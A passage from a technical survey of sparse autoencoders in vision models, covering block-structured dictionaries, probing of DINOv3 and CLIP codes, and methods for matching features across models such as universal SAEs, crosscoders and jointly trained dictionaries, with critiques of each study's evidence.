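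distance ≈ 5 + 5 (sin φ − cos φ)

would be accurate to about 0.2 metres. A single latent in the direction of sin φ − cos φ would do just as well for this task, but the SAE learns its latents without distance labels and has no particular reason to find that direction. For a quantity that goes all the way around a circle, such as the direction of a curve, no single direction is enough. The cosine is the same at 60 and 300 degrees, for example, so the sine is needed to tell them apart.

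*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) develops autoencoders of this kind. For each input, two of its three designs keep the blocks with the largest norms and set the rest to zero, while the third shrinks every block and removes the weakest. A block's norm shows how strongly a concept is present, and the values within the block show which variation of the concept it is.

They first tested the idea on artificial data, in which each activation was the sum of four out of 128 known shapes, half of them line segments and half curved, such as circles and spheres. On average, one block recovered between 93 and 97% of a shape's variance, compared with 53% for a TopK SAE, even though the SAE could use as many latents as the shape had dimensions. This is good evidence that blocks work when the data have this structure.

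There is also some evidence for such structure in real vision models. In InceptionV1, an older convolutional network, single neurons and SAE latents each respond to a narrow range of curve directions, while one block covers the full circle. In DINOv3, DINOv2's successor, the average block used only two to four dimensions, even when the researchers allowed it 16. They also rendered twelve 3D models under a moving artificial sun and found a block of three latents whose norm followed the amount of light at every sun height. But they seem to have found and checked this block on the same images, so some of the agreement may come from how they chose it.

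### Probing single latents and blocks on three tasks

To test whether the codes are useful across tasks, Fel and colleagues trained autoencoders on DINOv3's activations for ImageNet, then froze both the autoencoders and DINOv3. They trained linear probes on the codes for ImageNet classification, ADE20K segmentation and depth estimation on NYUv2, a dataset of indoor scenes. Some codes consisted of single latents and others of blocks. The baseline was the same kind of probe trained on DINOv3's raw activations.

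| Task | Values the probe reads | Codes compared with raw activations |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classification | Largest absolute value over the patches | Better |
| ADE20K segmentation | Values on each patch | Close, but no better |
| NYUv2 depth estimation | Values on each patch | Close, but no better |

Performance on all three tasks improved as more blocks were active. The researchers plot the scores but don't list them, and in their summary they don't say how much better the blocks did than single latents, even for depth.

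The codes' advantage on ImageNet may come from pooling. If the baseline used the same maximum over patches, this put it at a disadvantage, because max pooling suits raw coordinates poorly, as described earlier. The codes had no advantage on the two tasks that need no pooling. All of these probes could use the whole code, so the results show that the code keeps the information, but not that a few latents or blocks hold it.

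Another experiment limited the probe to one block per ImageNet class. The best single block had a higher F1 than the best single latent at every level of sparsity, and the gap grew with block size. But the researchers used the labels to fit a direction within each block, so a block of three is more like a three-feature probe than a one-feature probe. A fairer comparison would let the ordinary SAE use three latents as well.

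Depth estimation also needs a more accurate reconstruction than classification or segmentation. The researchers rounded DINOv3's activations more and more coarsely and passed them to probes trained on the original activations. Classification and segmentation were almost unaffected until R² fell to about 0.8, while depth needed an R² of about 0.9 to keep 95% of its accuracy. An SAE with an R² of 0.85 could therefore look adequate on ImageNet while losing information that matters for depth. Rounding errors differ from SAE errors, so these thresholds are only a rough guide.

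### CLIP before and after adaptation

Lim and colleagues used PatchSAE, the CLIP autoencoder described earlier, to study what happens when the model itself changes. They compared ordinary CLIP with CLIP adapted by MaPLe, which adds trainable vectors to the inputs of the image and text encoders and to some of their early layers. CLIP's own weights stay frozen, but the added vectors influence the other tokens through attention, so the activations can still change.

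They first checked that CLIP uses the latents. They replaced the output of block 11 with PatchSAE's reconstruction and measured zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet:

| Output of block 11 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original activations | 68.25% |
| Reconstruction with all latents on | 64.82% |
| Reconstruction with all latents off | 0.1% |

Guessing among 1,000 classes would give 0.1% accuracy. The researchers then identified the latents that were active most often for each class. Switching these off greatly reduced accuracy, while switching off the same number of random latents had little effect. This is causal evidence, which a probe alone can't provide, that the rest of CLIP uses the class-specific latents.

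Keeping only those latents and switching off the rest is a less convincing test because, if each image keeps the latents for its own class, as the description suggests, the choice of latents reveals some information about the correct class.

The main experiment covered 11 datasets. The researchers trained MaPLe on a few labelled images for half of each dataset's classes, then tested it separately on those classes and on the other half. They used the same PatchSAE for both models and compared the most active latents for each class. They counted a latent as high if it ranked in the top 50 and as low if it ranked outside the top 100. The table gives the average number of latents per class for the classes MaPLe trained on, along with both models' accuracy.

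| Dataset | High in both | High to low | Low to high | CLIP | MaPLe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 11.05 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 69.88% | 73.80% |
| Caltech-101 | 11.25 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 92.57% | 97.49% |
| Flowers102 | 10.81 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 56.32% | 88.07% |
| DTD (textures) | 8.85 | 0.32 | 1.68 | 53.12% | 75.17% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 6.90 | 0.50 | 4.10 | 42.61% | 73.07% |

In the clearest case, Flowers102, accuracy rose by almost 32 points although hardly any latents moved between the high and low groups. Lim and colleagues conclude that adaptation mostly linked existing concepts to the right classes instead of creating new ones. When they kept the same number of top latents in both models, MaPLe also classified images more accurately than CLIP. Some of the new links may be in the text encoder, which MaPLe also adapts, because CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with the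 text for each class.

The results on classes not used in training support this interpretation. Across the 11 datasets, MaPLe improved accuracy by an average of 12.5 points on the classes it trained on, but by only 0.1 points on the others. If adaptation had improved CLIP's recognition of flowers or aircraft in general, accuracy on the other classes should have risen too.

EuroSAT is the main exception. Its images differ greatly from ordinary photographs, and an average of 4.1 latents per class went from low to high. In the cases the researchers examined, these latents were relevant to the class, while some irrelevant ones became less active. They treat this as early evidence that adaptation can also change which concepts CLIP detects. DTD shows a smaller change, with 1.68 latents per class going from low to high. A latent for "striped" might therefore be less stable under adaptation than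 one for a type of flower.

A shared dictionary makes the two models easy to compare, but it can hide new concepts. If MaPLe created a direction that ordinary CLIP never used, PatchSAE would have no latent for it, and its information would end up in the reconstruction error or in poorly matching latents. The researchers partly addressed this by training another SAE on a version of MaPLe adapted to ImageNet, and the experiments with switched-off latents gave consistent results. But adaptation moved very few latents on ImageNet, so training an SAE on the EuroSAT version would be a stronger test.

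They also did not test full fine-tuning, which updates the model's own weights and could change the features much more. In the AlexNet experiments described earlier, further training concentrated each class in far fewer fc-7 units. After full fine-tuning, it makes sense to check whether the old latents still respond to the same images and whether a new search finds better ones.

### Text latents inside a vision-language model

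Chen, Gallifant and colleagues studied a larger change in a short paper that they describe as work in progress. LLaVA answers questions about images by converting the output of a CLIP image encoder into vectors that a language model can process. Its developers then fine-tune the language model on questions and answers about images. The researchers used a version built on Gemma-2B and applied SAEs that others had trained on the original Gemma-2B. They tested whether latents from a text model would still make sense when the fine-tuned model processed images.

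The images came from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The researchers counted how often each latent appeared in 100 images from each class, and compared the most common latents with automatically generated descriptions of what they mean in text.

| Class | Layer | Description of the latent in text | Images out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 0 | Cooking recipes and server deployment | 30 |
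| Dolphin | 10 | Underwater animals and marine research | 88 |
| Skyscraper | 12 | Buildings and structures | 87 |
| Boy | 12 | Clothing | 89 |
| Cloud | 12 | Divine creation and celestial glory | 92 |
| Cloud | 12 | Cloud computing and infrastructure | 89 |

The middle layers gave much better matches than the first layer. Some latents clearly kept a related meaning. For example, one for marine animals in text also fired on most photographs of dolphins. The cloud computing latent is harder to interpret. It may respond to the word "cloud" in any sense, in which case its description is too narrow, or its meaning may have changed when the developers trained the model on images.

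The counts also measure only how many images of a class a latent appears in. The researchers removed latents that appeared more than 1,000 times across the 10,000 images, but a latent could still appear in 88 dolphin images and more than 900 others, which would make its precision for "dolphin" about 9%.

Chen and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the SAE latents and report that these nearly matched LLaVA's image encoder, which had a macro F1 (the average F1 over the classes) of 0.85. A probe on LLaVA's raw activations reached only 0.48, but it used a single token at the end of the image, while the SAE classifiers combined 576 image tokens. As in the language-model comparison by Kantamneni and colleagues, much of the difference could come from this pooling across tokens. The classifiers did best with many latents, and their performance fell noticeably when the researchers kept fewer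 than the ten strongest activations.

Good classification doesn't show that the latents kept their meanings, because a classifier can use any latent that separates the classes, whatever it responded to in text. Running the same sentences through Gemma-2B and LLaVA's language model and comparing each latent's values would test this more directly. It would also separate the effect of fine-tuning from the effect of switching from text to images.

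## How can features in two different models be matched?

Lim and colleagues could compare CLIP with its adapted version latent by latent because they used one dictionary for both. Latent numbers don't correspond between the dictionaries of separately trained models. For example, latent 17 may respond to stripes in a CLIP dictionary but to kitchens in a DINOv2 dictionary. The DINOv2 dictionary's stripe latent, if it has one, could have any other number.

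The numbering of latents is arbitrary even within one model, because swapping latents 17 and 40, along with their encoder weights and atoms, leaves every reconstruction unchanged. Comparing atoms across models doesn't help either. An atom for CLIP has one entry for each of CLIP's 768 units, and an atom for DINOv2 has one for each of DINOv2's. The entries refer to different units, so the cosine similarity between the two atoms is meaningless.

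A researcher can match features by running the same photographs through both models and checking which latents fire on the same photographs. She can do this after training a separate dictionary for each model, or she can train the dictionaries together so that a given latent, such as latent 17, has the same meaning in both.

### Looking for partners after training

The usual measure of similarity is correlation. For latent i of model A and latent j of model B, with values aᵢ and bⱼ on the same images,

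rᵢⱼ = cov(aᵢ, bⱼ) / (sd(aᵢ) × sd(bⱼ)).

Correlation ignores scale, so a latent with values up to 100 can match one with values up to 1. Computing it on patches is stricter than computing it on whole images, because the two latents have to fire in the same places in an image.

An early example is *Rosetta Neurons* (Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2023), which matched the units of an image generator to those of models that analyse images. The generator produced 1,600 images, and the other models processed them. The researchers then compared the activation maps of every possible pair of units and listed each unit's five nearest neighbours in the other model. They accepted a pair only if each unit was on the other's list, and called such pairs "best buddies". With a generator G and models D₁ to D_m, the common units are

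R(G, D₁, …, D_m) = {(j, k₁, …, k_m) : (j, kᵢ) ∈ BB(G, Dᵢ) for every i},

where BB is the set of best buddies. Each entry contains one unit of the generator and a partner for it in every other model.

The definition compares each model only with the generator. If the generator's unit has a correlation of 0.7 with a unit in D₁ and 0.7 with a unit in D₂, the correlation between those two units can still be as low as −0.02. Anyone claiming that D₁ and D₂ share a unit should therefore compare their units directly.

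*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) applies the idea to newer models. It pairs DiT (an image generator) with OpenCLIP (an open version of CLIP) at four sizes and shows the images that most activate the matched neurons. These images alone are weak evidence of a match, as with the "cat" units in AlexNet.

### One partner for every latent

Mutual nearest neighbours can leave many latents without a partner. Hungarian matching, named after the algorithm that computes it, gives every latent exactly one partner and maximises the total similarity. Suppose a researcher has these correlations:

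| Model A | B5: striped animals | B9: striped fabric | B31: glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| A17: stripes | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| A40: zebras | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| A52: metal | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

If she keeps only each latent's nearest neighbour, A17 matches B5 and A52 matches B31, because the latents in each pair are each other's nearest neighbours. B5 is also the nearest neighbour of A40, the zebra latent, but B5's nearest neighbour is A17, so A40 has no match.

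Hungarian matching chooses the assignment with the highest total correlation. Pairing A17 with B5 leaves A40 with B9, and the three correlations add up to 0.7 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 1.0. Pairing A17 with B9 and A40 with B5 gives 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 1.4, the highest of the six possible totals. The algorithm therefore pairs "stripes" with "striped fabric", although "striped animals" is a closer match, and leaves "striped animals" as a good match for the zebra latent.

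Both methods pair metal with glass, although their correlation is only 0.2. The researcher therefore needs a minimum correlation for counting a pair as a match.

Neither result describes the stripe latent well. Model B has separate latents for stripes on animals and stripes on fabric, so A17 corresponds to B5 and B9 together. A one-to-one match can't represent that, and this kind of feature splitting can make two models look more different than they are. A researcher could instead train a sparse probe to predict A17's activity from a few of model B's latents.

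The search also produces matches by chance. Suppose each dictionary has 1,000 unrelated latents, each of which fires on exactly one of 1,600 images. Any pair has a 1 in 1,600 chance of firing on the same image, which would give a correlation of 1. Among the million possible pairs, about 625 would match perfectly by chance. The matches therefore need to be tested on new images, just as de Varda and colleagues tested theirs on new sentences.

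### One code for several models

The other approach is to train the dictionaries together. In a universal sparse autoencoder (USAE), which Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, introduced, each model has its own encoder and decoder, but the code from any one model must rebuild the activations of all of them. At each training step, the procedure picks a model i at random, encodes its activations, passes the code to every decoder, and adds up the errors:

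L = Σⱼ ‖A⁽ʲ⁾ − Eᵢ(A⁽ⁱ⁾) D⁽ʲ⁾‖.

Here A⁽ʲ⁾ contains the activations of model j, Eᵢ is the encoder for model i, and D⁽ʲ⁾ is the dictionary for model j. The procedure then updates the encoder and dictionary of model i.

If latent 17 fires when DINOv2 processes a zebra, every decoder has to use latent 17 to rebuild its own model's response to that zebra. When another model's response is encoded instead, that model's encoder reduces the error by firing latent 17 on zebras too, so the latent numbers come to have the same meaning across models.

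The researchers trained a TopK version with 6,144 latents on the final layers of DINOv2, SigLIP and a vision transformer called ViT. SigLIP learned from captioned images, much like CLIP, and ViT learned to predict ImageNet classes. The code from each model explained some of the variation in the activations of the others.

To find out which latents the models share, they counted how often each one fires. If pᵢ is the share of a latent's firings that come from model i, and M is the number of models, the latent's firing entropy is

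FE = −(1 / log M) Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ.

A latent that fires equally often in all three models has an entropy of 1. One that fires equally often in two and never in the third has an entropy of log 2 / log 3, or about 0.63. Over 1,000 latents had an entropy close to 1, a second group clustered around 0.6, and only a few were below 0.2.

Entropy compares only a latent's totals in each model, so in a comparison of two models, a latent that fires on 100 zebras in ViT and 100 kitchens in SigLIP would look perfectly shared. The researchers also measured the proportion of a latent's firings that occur on the same patches in all three models. This was between 50 and 80% for about 100 of the most important latents. Overall, it was 27% for DINOv2, 33% for ViT and 34% for SigLIP, so even in a dictionary trained for agreement, most firings in one model were not matched in both of the others.

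Thasarathan and colleagues conclude that the most important latents are also the most universal. They measured importance by a latent's average contribution to the reconstruction and found a correlation of 0.63 with the number of shared firings, or 0.89 among latents with at least 1,000 shared firings. But a latent that fires often tends to score highly on both measures, so some of this correlation may reflect how common the concepts are.

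Several latents that fired only for DINOv2 responded to converging perspective lines, tilted views and the corners of boxes. Some that fired only for SigLIP responded to both an object and its written form, such as a star and the word "star". These patterns fit how the models learned, since DINOv2's training compares different views of the same image and SigLIP's involves text.

**Crosscoders** add the models' codes together. For two models, the code is

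z = E_A(x_A) + E_B(x_B),

where x_A and x_B are the activations for the same image. Each decoder rebuilds its own model's activations from the sum. There is only one code for each image, so the two models can't disagree about it. This also means that only one encoder has to detect a concept. If ViT's encoder gives latent 17 a value of 0.9 on a zebra and DINOv2's gives it 0, the sum is still 0.9, and both decoders can use it.

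### A shared dictionary with private remainders

A USAE has a separate atom for each latent in each model. *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (Zhu and Luo, 2026) instead uses one dictionary for all the models and gives each model a private dictionary for what the shared one doesn't capture.

Their method first passes each model's activations through a fixed random projection, so that they all have 768 dimensions. A single TopK encoder then turns them into a code z with 6,144 latents, at most 32 of them active. Each latent has a gate g between 0 and 1, which divides its value between the two kinds of dictionary:

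z_shared = g × z

z_private = (1 − g) × z.

The reconstruction for model i is

âᵢ = z_shared D_shared + z_private D_private,ᵢ.

The training loss has four parts. One is the error of the full reconstruction, and another is the error when only the shared dictionary contributes, which stops the private dictionaries from doing all the work. A third pushes each gate towards 0 or 1. The fourth rewards agreement between models, mainly through the overlap of their shared codes:

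overlap = Σ min(z_A, z_B) / Σ max(z_A, z_B).

For example, the codes (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.5) have an overlap of 0.5 / 1.5, or one third.

On ViT, SigLIP and DINOv2, the shared dictionary reached an average R² of 0.54 alone and 0.60 with the private dictionaries. An ordinary SAE for a single model reached 0.71. Zhu and Luo compare the 0.54 with the scores for rebuilding one model's activations from another model's code, which were 0.20 for a USAE and 0.41 for *SPARC*, a method that makes all the models use the same active latents.

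The 0.54 isn't directly comparable because it comes from encoding a model's activations and rebuilding those same activations. It doesn't test whether ViT's code can predict DINOv2's activations.

The average R² of 0.54 also can't mean that the three models share 54% of their concepts. Because the models share one dictionary, identical shared codes would give identical reconstructions. But the random projections point each model's activations in unrelated directions, so the three vectors for a photograph should be nearly perpendicular, and the best single reconstruction of three perpendicular vectors has an average R² of one third. To reach 0.54, the models' shared codes must differ, presumably because some "shared" latents contribute more to one model's reconstruction than to the others'.

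The retrieval results support this reading. In a version with four models, the researchers took an image's shared reconstruction from one model and looked for the most similar reconstruction from another, among 5,000 images. The same image ranked first in 3% of cases and in the top 50 in 21%, compared with 0.02% and 1% by chance. The codes therefore have something in common, but identical codes would have found the right image every time. Giving more weight to shared reconstruction during training also made retrieval considerably worse, as expected if this reading is right.

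### Translation and concept consistency

"Aligned" can mean that one model's code rebuilds another model's activations, or that both models have the same code. Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, separate these properties. With E for a model's encoder and D for its decoder, they are

**translation:** D_B(E_A(x_A)) = x_B

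**concept consistency:** E_A(x_A) = E_B(x_B).

Each has a corresponding training loss, averaged over images:

L_translation = ‖D_B(E_A(x_A)) − x_B‖²

L_consistency = ‖E_A(x_A) − E_B(x_B)‖².

If both autoencoders reconstruct perfectly, consistency guarantees translation. The codes are equal, so decoding A's code with B's decoder gives D_B(E_B(x_B)), which is x_B.

Perfect translation from model A to model B doesn't guarantee that their latents match. Suppose B's dictionary has two identical stripe atoms, numbers 17 and 40, and A's encoder uses latent 17 for stripes while B's uses latent 40. Decoding A's code through B's atom 17 gives exactly the right activations, but a stripe probe on latent 17 would not detect stripes in B's code. Ruling this out would require B's decoder to give a different output for every code. That is impossible in general with 6,144 latents and 768 dimensions, although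 sparsity rules out many of the codes that would share an output.

Dhimoila and colleagues suggest that this can easily happen in a USAE. Each model may at first learn stripes separately, under a different number. Copying an atom is then an easy way to reduce the translation error, and the training objective doesn't reward merging the copies later.

They tested both properties on the same three models, ViT, DINOv2 and SigLIP, using ImageNet and BatchTopK SAEs with 6,144 latents. They called their jointly trained SAEs coupled SAEs, or CoSAEs. In one test, a strict form of probe transfer between models, they trained a sparse probe for ImageNet's classes on one model, then used the same weights on the same-numbered features of another without refitting.

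*Sparse Probing for Transferable Concept Features in Vision Models* transfers a probe from model A to model B in two ways. To test translation, it builds the probe from atoms. If the weights are αᵢ and A's atoms are dᵢᴬ, the probe reads A's original activations along the direction Σ αᵢdᵢᴬ. The probe for B keeps the same weights but uses B's atoms. To test consistency, the paper applies the weights directly to the codes, so a probe on A's latent 17 becomes a probe on B's latent 17.

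The table shows the accuracy in the new model. Guessing would give 0.001.

| Training objective, in addition to reconstruction | Probe built from atoms | Probe on matched latents |
|---|---|---|
| None (independent SAEs) | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Translation | 0.535 | 0.190 |
| Consistency | 0.000 | 0.460 |
| Both | 0.545 | 0.469 |

After training for translation, probes transferred well through atoms but much less well through latents. In the model it was trained on, the probe had an accuracy of about 0.77 whether it used atoms or latents. When moved to another model, the probe built from atoms lost less than a third of its accuracy, while the probe on latents lost about three quarters. A researcher who wants to find a concept in one model and use the same latent in another can't rely on translation training alone.

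The consistency result is harder to interpret. In theory, matching codes should have produced good translation, but the accuracy through atoms was zero. Probes on latents within a single model also scored 0.000 in this run, although the paper's main text says that concept quality stayed high for all objectives. A probe that fails on its original model should also fail after transfer, so the transfer accuracy of 0.460 needs checking. The run that combined both objectives also had a lower accuracy within a single model (0.323) than after transfer (0.469).

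The split was less extreme in the same experiment on two language models, Gemma and Llama. Translation training gave 0.435 through atoms and 0.182 through latents, while consistency training gave 0.223 through atoms and 0.278 through latents.

### What the zero for independent SAEs means

For independent SAEs, the appendix describes carrying each weight over to the latent with the same number, and it doesn't mention matching the latents first. Because the numbering is arbitrary, this test would fail even if every latent had a perfect match in the other dictionary. The 0.000 therefore doesn't show that the three models have no concepts in common.

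In a separate experiment, the same researchers created two artificial views of the same data from 32 known factors and trained an SAE on each view. When the views shared all the factors, the SAEs reconstructed both views almost perfectly, but only 2.5% of the factors had the same latent number in both SAEs.

One could find out what the independent vision SAEs share by matching their features with the Hungarian algorithm on half of the images, renumbering one dictionary to follow the matches, and repeating the probe transfer on the other half.

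### Crosscoders without the sum

The researchers also combined three tests into a consistency score. One is the probe transfer on latents. The other two delete latents chosen in one model and check whether the same deletion removes the same information in another. The researchers set the deletion results to zero when the probe's accuracy is below about 0.1, so the whole score is zero when the probe fails.

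| Method | Translation score | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder, summed code | 0.596 | 0.794 |
| Crosscoder, each encoder alone | 0.319 | 0.000 |
| USAE | 0.731 | 0.435 |
| CoSAE with 1% paired data | 0.732 | 0.795 |

The crosscoder's score of 0.794 is little evidence of agreement between models. A probe on the summed code gets the same input for both models, so transferring it to the "other" model changes nothing. When each encoder had to produce its own code, the score fell to zero.

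The crosscoder may still be useful for studying two models side by side, since a researcher can compare the atoms each decoder uses for the same latent. But an application with access to only one model can't use the summed code, and the encoders didn't work as substitutes for it.

### Training with few matched images

Matched inputs are easy to get for two vision models, because both can process the same photograph. They are scarcer when one model takes images and the other takes text, so Dhimoila and colleagues tested objectives that don't need them.

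One way to match features is to check whether the translated activations, or the values of each latent, have the same distribution in both models, without checking individual images. But if stripes and dots are equally common and produce similar values, swapping them leaves the distributions unchanged. On the vision models, the distributional losses alone gave a consistency score of zero.

Cycle consistency checks a translation by going from model A to model B and back, then comparing the result with the starting point. A system that turns stripes into dots on the way out and dots into stripes on the way back would pass this check, even though it matches the wrong features. Training for cycle consistency gave a translation score of 0.072 and a consistency score of zero.

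A few matched images can be enough to identify which latents correspond. The best version combined both distributional losses with translation and consistency losses computed only on the matched images.

| Share of images with known pairs | Translation score | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, without distributional losses | 0.733 | 0.619 |
| 10% | 0.729 | 0.813 |
| 1% | 0.732 | 0.795 |
| 0.1% | 0.602 | 0.544 |

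Using one per cent of the data worked at least as well as using all of it. The pairs alone gave fairly good results, but reaching the level of full supervision required the distributional losses.

One per cent is still about 12,000 photographs. The "unpaired" images were also easier than real unpaired data, because both models received the same ImageNet photographs in shuffled order. The losses therefore compared distributions that came from identical images. Photographs and unrelated text would differ in which concepts they contain and how often, so 1% might not be enough for them.

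### Do people see the matches?

All of these scores depend on ImageNet's labels or on reconstructions. To check them against human judgement, Dhimoila and colleagues showed people the images that most activate a latent in one model, along with two sets of images from another model. One set came from the latent with the same number and the other from a random latent. The participants chose the set that looked more like the first model's images.

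Eight people, all colleagues or relatives of the researchers, completed 2,063 trials:

| Latents shown | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Independent SAEs | 51.7% |
| CoSAE, probe transfers badly (accuracy below 0.2) | 58.6% |
| CoSAE, probe transfers well (accuracy above 0.9) | 66.5% |

In every group, the probe's accuracy on its original model was above 0.9, so the difference comes from the match rather than from the quality of the first latent. After adjusting for differences between participants and latents, the odds of a correct choice were 1.5 times as high for well-matched latents as for badly matched ones (95% interval 1.24 to 1.81).

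The score therefore reflects something people can see. But even when the probe transferred almost perfectly, people chose the wrong set a third of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Two latents can thus support the same classifier without looking like the same concept to a person, or their top images may be a poor guide to what they do.

### Trained agreement as evidence

All the methods that train dictionaries together reward agreement, so finding agreement afterwards is weak evidence that the models already had it.

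Suppose ViT has a single direction for golden retrievers, while DINOv2 has separate directions for golden fur, floppy ears and muzzles. An SAE trained only on DINOv2 might never learn a golden retriever latent. Joint training trains DINOv2's encoder to add the three cues together, because ViT's decoder uses the same latents to reconstruct ViT's golden retriever direction. Latent 17 then fires on golden retrievers in both models, even though only ViT had a single direction for them. The match shows that the information is present in DINOv2, but not that it was concentrated in one direction.

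Testing on new images answers part of the objection. If ViT's code predicts DINOv2's activations on images not used in training, the two models must have some information in common, but this does not establish that they share features.

A stronger test would use a model held out of training. Zhu and Luo froze their encoder, gates and shared dictionary, then applied them to CLIP, which they had not used in training. The shared dictionary reached an R² of 0.48 or 0.50, depending on the loss weights. With a private dictionary added, the total R² was 0.83.

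However, the researchers replaced the random projection with a trained linear adapter for CLIP and trained a new private dictionary. The adapter could rotate and stretch CLIP's activations to suit the frozen parts, which may explain why the total R² was much higher than the 0.60 for the models the method was designed around. The researchers didn't repeat this test with a random shared dictionary. If an adapter could reach an R² of 0.45 with random atoms, the 0.50 would be very weak evidence of shared concepts.

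Private dictionaries also help, because they can hold features specific to one model. Without them, the shared code has to include everything a model needs, and training may force unrelated features into the same latent. But the loss weights affect how much ends up in each dictionary. Zhu and Luo acknowledge that the split is sensitive to the weight on the gates and that there is no principled way to choose that weight.

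The best evidence that joint training does not invent agreement comes from data in which the shared factors are known. In the artificial experiment described above, Dhimoila and colleagues also created a version with eight shared factors and 24 private ones in each view, and another with no shared factors. If joint training invented agreement, it should have produced false matches, especially in the version with no shared factors.

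| Shared factors | Training | Shared factors with the same latent number | Private factors recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 32 | Reconstruction only | 2.5% | 100% |
| 8 of 32 | Translation | 97.5% | 98.8% |
| None | Reconstruction only | – | 100% |
| None | Translation | – | 100% |

Translation training found nearly all the shared factors and kept nearly all the private ones. When the views shared no factors, a test for correlated latents found no matches after translation training in any of the five runs. However, reconstruction R² fell from 0.994 to 0.847 when the views shared only some of their factors.

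A second check was less reassuring. In the version without shared factors, the researchers changed one private factor, encoded the result, and decoded it into the other view, this time with all the losses active. The output still moved noticeably along one of the other view's factors. The average strength was 0.45 on a normalised scale, only slightly higher than when the latents were shuffled. A decoder always produces output in its own model's terms, so a translated feature can look meaningful even if the models don't share it.

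These controls show that joint training can avoid creating false matches. That result may not carry over to DINOv2 or SigLIP, because the artificial data had independent private factors, a linear structure and enough latents for every factor. Real concepts such as golden fur and floppy ears often occur together, which makes the golden retriever example possible.

For a more direct comparison on real models, Thasarathan and colleagues trained an ordinary SAE on each model and used Hungarian matching to pair its atoms with the USAE's atoms for the same model. Cosine similarity is meaningful here because both sets of atoms describe the same units. The share of USAE atoms that had a partner with a similarity above 0.5 was 38% for ViT, 26% for DINOv2 and 23% for SigLIP. In a set of random atoms, none had a partner above that threshold.

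The overlap was higher among the 1,000 latents that fired together most often, with an average similarity of 0.65 for DINOv2, 0.52 for ViT and 0.40 for SigLIP. So some of the most widely shared latents probably exist without joint training. Thasarathan and colleagues interpret the rest as shared concepts that ordinary SAEs miss, but these latents could also be combinations created by joint training. The low overlap doesn't show which explanation is right, because two ordinary SAEs trained on the same model from different random starts can also learn different atoms.

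## When does a comparison between models show a shared representation?

Two models can detect stripes equally well while responding to different things. Suppose one-latent probes on CLIP and DINOv2 each classify 90% of the same photographs correctly. If both probes make the same mistakes, they agree on every photograph. If they never make a mistake on the same photograph, one of them is wrong on 20% of the photographs, so they agree on 80%. If their mistakes are independent, both are right on 81% (0.9 × 0.9) and both are wrong on 1% (0.1 × 0.1), so they agree on 82%.

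Two equally accurate probes can therefore agree on anywhere from 80% to 100% of examples. Even 82% agreement is no evidence of a shared representation, because two probes with unrelated mistakes would reach it.

### Agreement among images with the same label

Two accurate stripe probes must agree fairly often because both usually match the label. To find out whether they have anything else in common, a researcher can compare them separately on striped and unstriped photographs. The table shows a hypothetical case in which half of the photographs have stripes and both probes are 90% accurate in each half. "Yes" and "no" are coded as 1 and 0.

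| Mistakes of the two probes | Agreement | Correlation, all photographs | Correlation, same label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Independent | 82% | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| Never on the same photograph | 80% | 0.60 | −0.11 |

When the mistakes are independent, the overall correlation of 0.64 comes entirely from the label, even though it looks like a decent match. Overall agreement is even less informative for rare concepts. If 1% of the photographs have stripes, two probes that always answer "no" are both 99% accurate and agree on every photograph.

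The same problem affects the latents' values. Suppose the CLIP latent has the value 8 on zebras and 4 on window blinds, the DINOv2 latent has 4 on zebras and 8 on blinds, and both are 0 on everything else. Each separates striped from unstriped photographs perfectly. If a quarter of the photographs show zebras and a quarter show blinds, the correlation between the two latents is 0.64 across all photographs but −1 among the striped ones.

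A positive correlation within a label still needs checking, because wrong labels can produce one. Suppose 5% of the photographs labelled "unstriped" do have stripes, and each probe classifies 90% of truly striped photographs and 10% of the others as striped, with independent errors. The two probes' outputs then have a correlation of about 0.25 among the photographs labelled "unstriped". A common cue has a similar effect. If both probes respond to dry grassland, both will score zebras highest among the striped photographs, although neither has detected a stripe.

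### When one model scores lower

A lower score does not show that a model lacks the concept unless the comparison treats both models alike. The six-dataset comparison by Choi and colleagues is more careful than most because it uses two vision models of the same size and applies the same procedure to each. The table lists what a fair comparison has to keep the same.

| Condition | How a difference can mislead | CLIP and DINOv2 |
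|---|---|---|
| Layer | A concept may be compact in one block and spread out in the next | Penultimate layer in both |
| Pooling | A maximum over more patches has more chances to catch a stray activation | 196 patches and 256 patches |
| Dictionary size | A larger dictionary may split the concept | 12,288 latents in both |
| L0 | Each latent may carry less of the evidence when more are active | About 128 in both |
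| SAE quality | A poor reconstruction may lose the concept | Often better for DINOv2 |
| Training images | Scarce examples lead to worse latents and worse selection | ImageNet for the SAEs, then 50 images per category, in both |
| Candidate features | A longer list has a better best entry, partly by luck | All latents in both |

Two of the rows are unequal even here. DINOv2's smaller patches give its SAE more activations per image to learn from, and its dictionaries tend to reconstruct better. For example, TopK SAEs with 3,072 latents and 32 active at a time had an R² of 0.96 on DINOv2 and 0.93 on CLIP, so the CLIP dictionary lost almost twice as much of the variation. Allowing CLIP more active latents could close that gap, but then L0 would differ. Since R² and L0 can't always both be matched, it makes sense to compare the models over a range of L0 values and check whether the same one stays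 ahead.

Comparing models at the penultimate block is less equal than it seems, because that block may have a different function in a model trained on captions than in a self-supervised one. It is fairer to choose the best layer for each model using validation images.

The choice of SAE design can change which model scores higher. With five latents per probe, the average scores given earlier are equal for TopK, but CLIP leads by 0.05 with ConSDL and DINOv2 leads by 0.05 with Matryoshka. These gaps are much larger than the variation between training runs, which was about 0.01 or less. A researcher who tried only one design could have reported either model as the more compact one, depending on the design. The choice of datasets also matters, since DINOv2 did better on textures and CLIP did better on dishes and faces.

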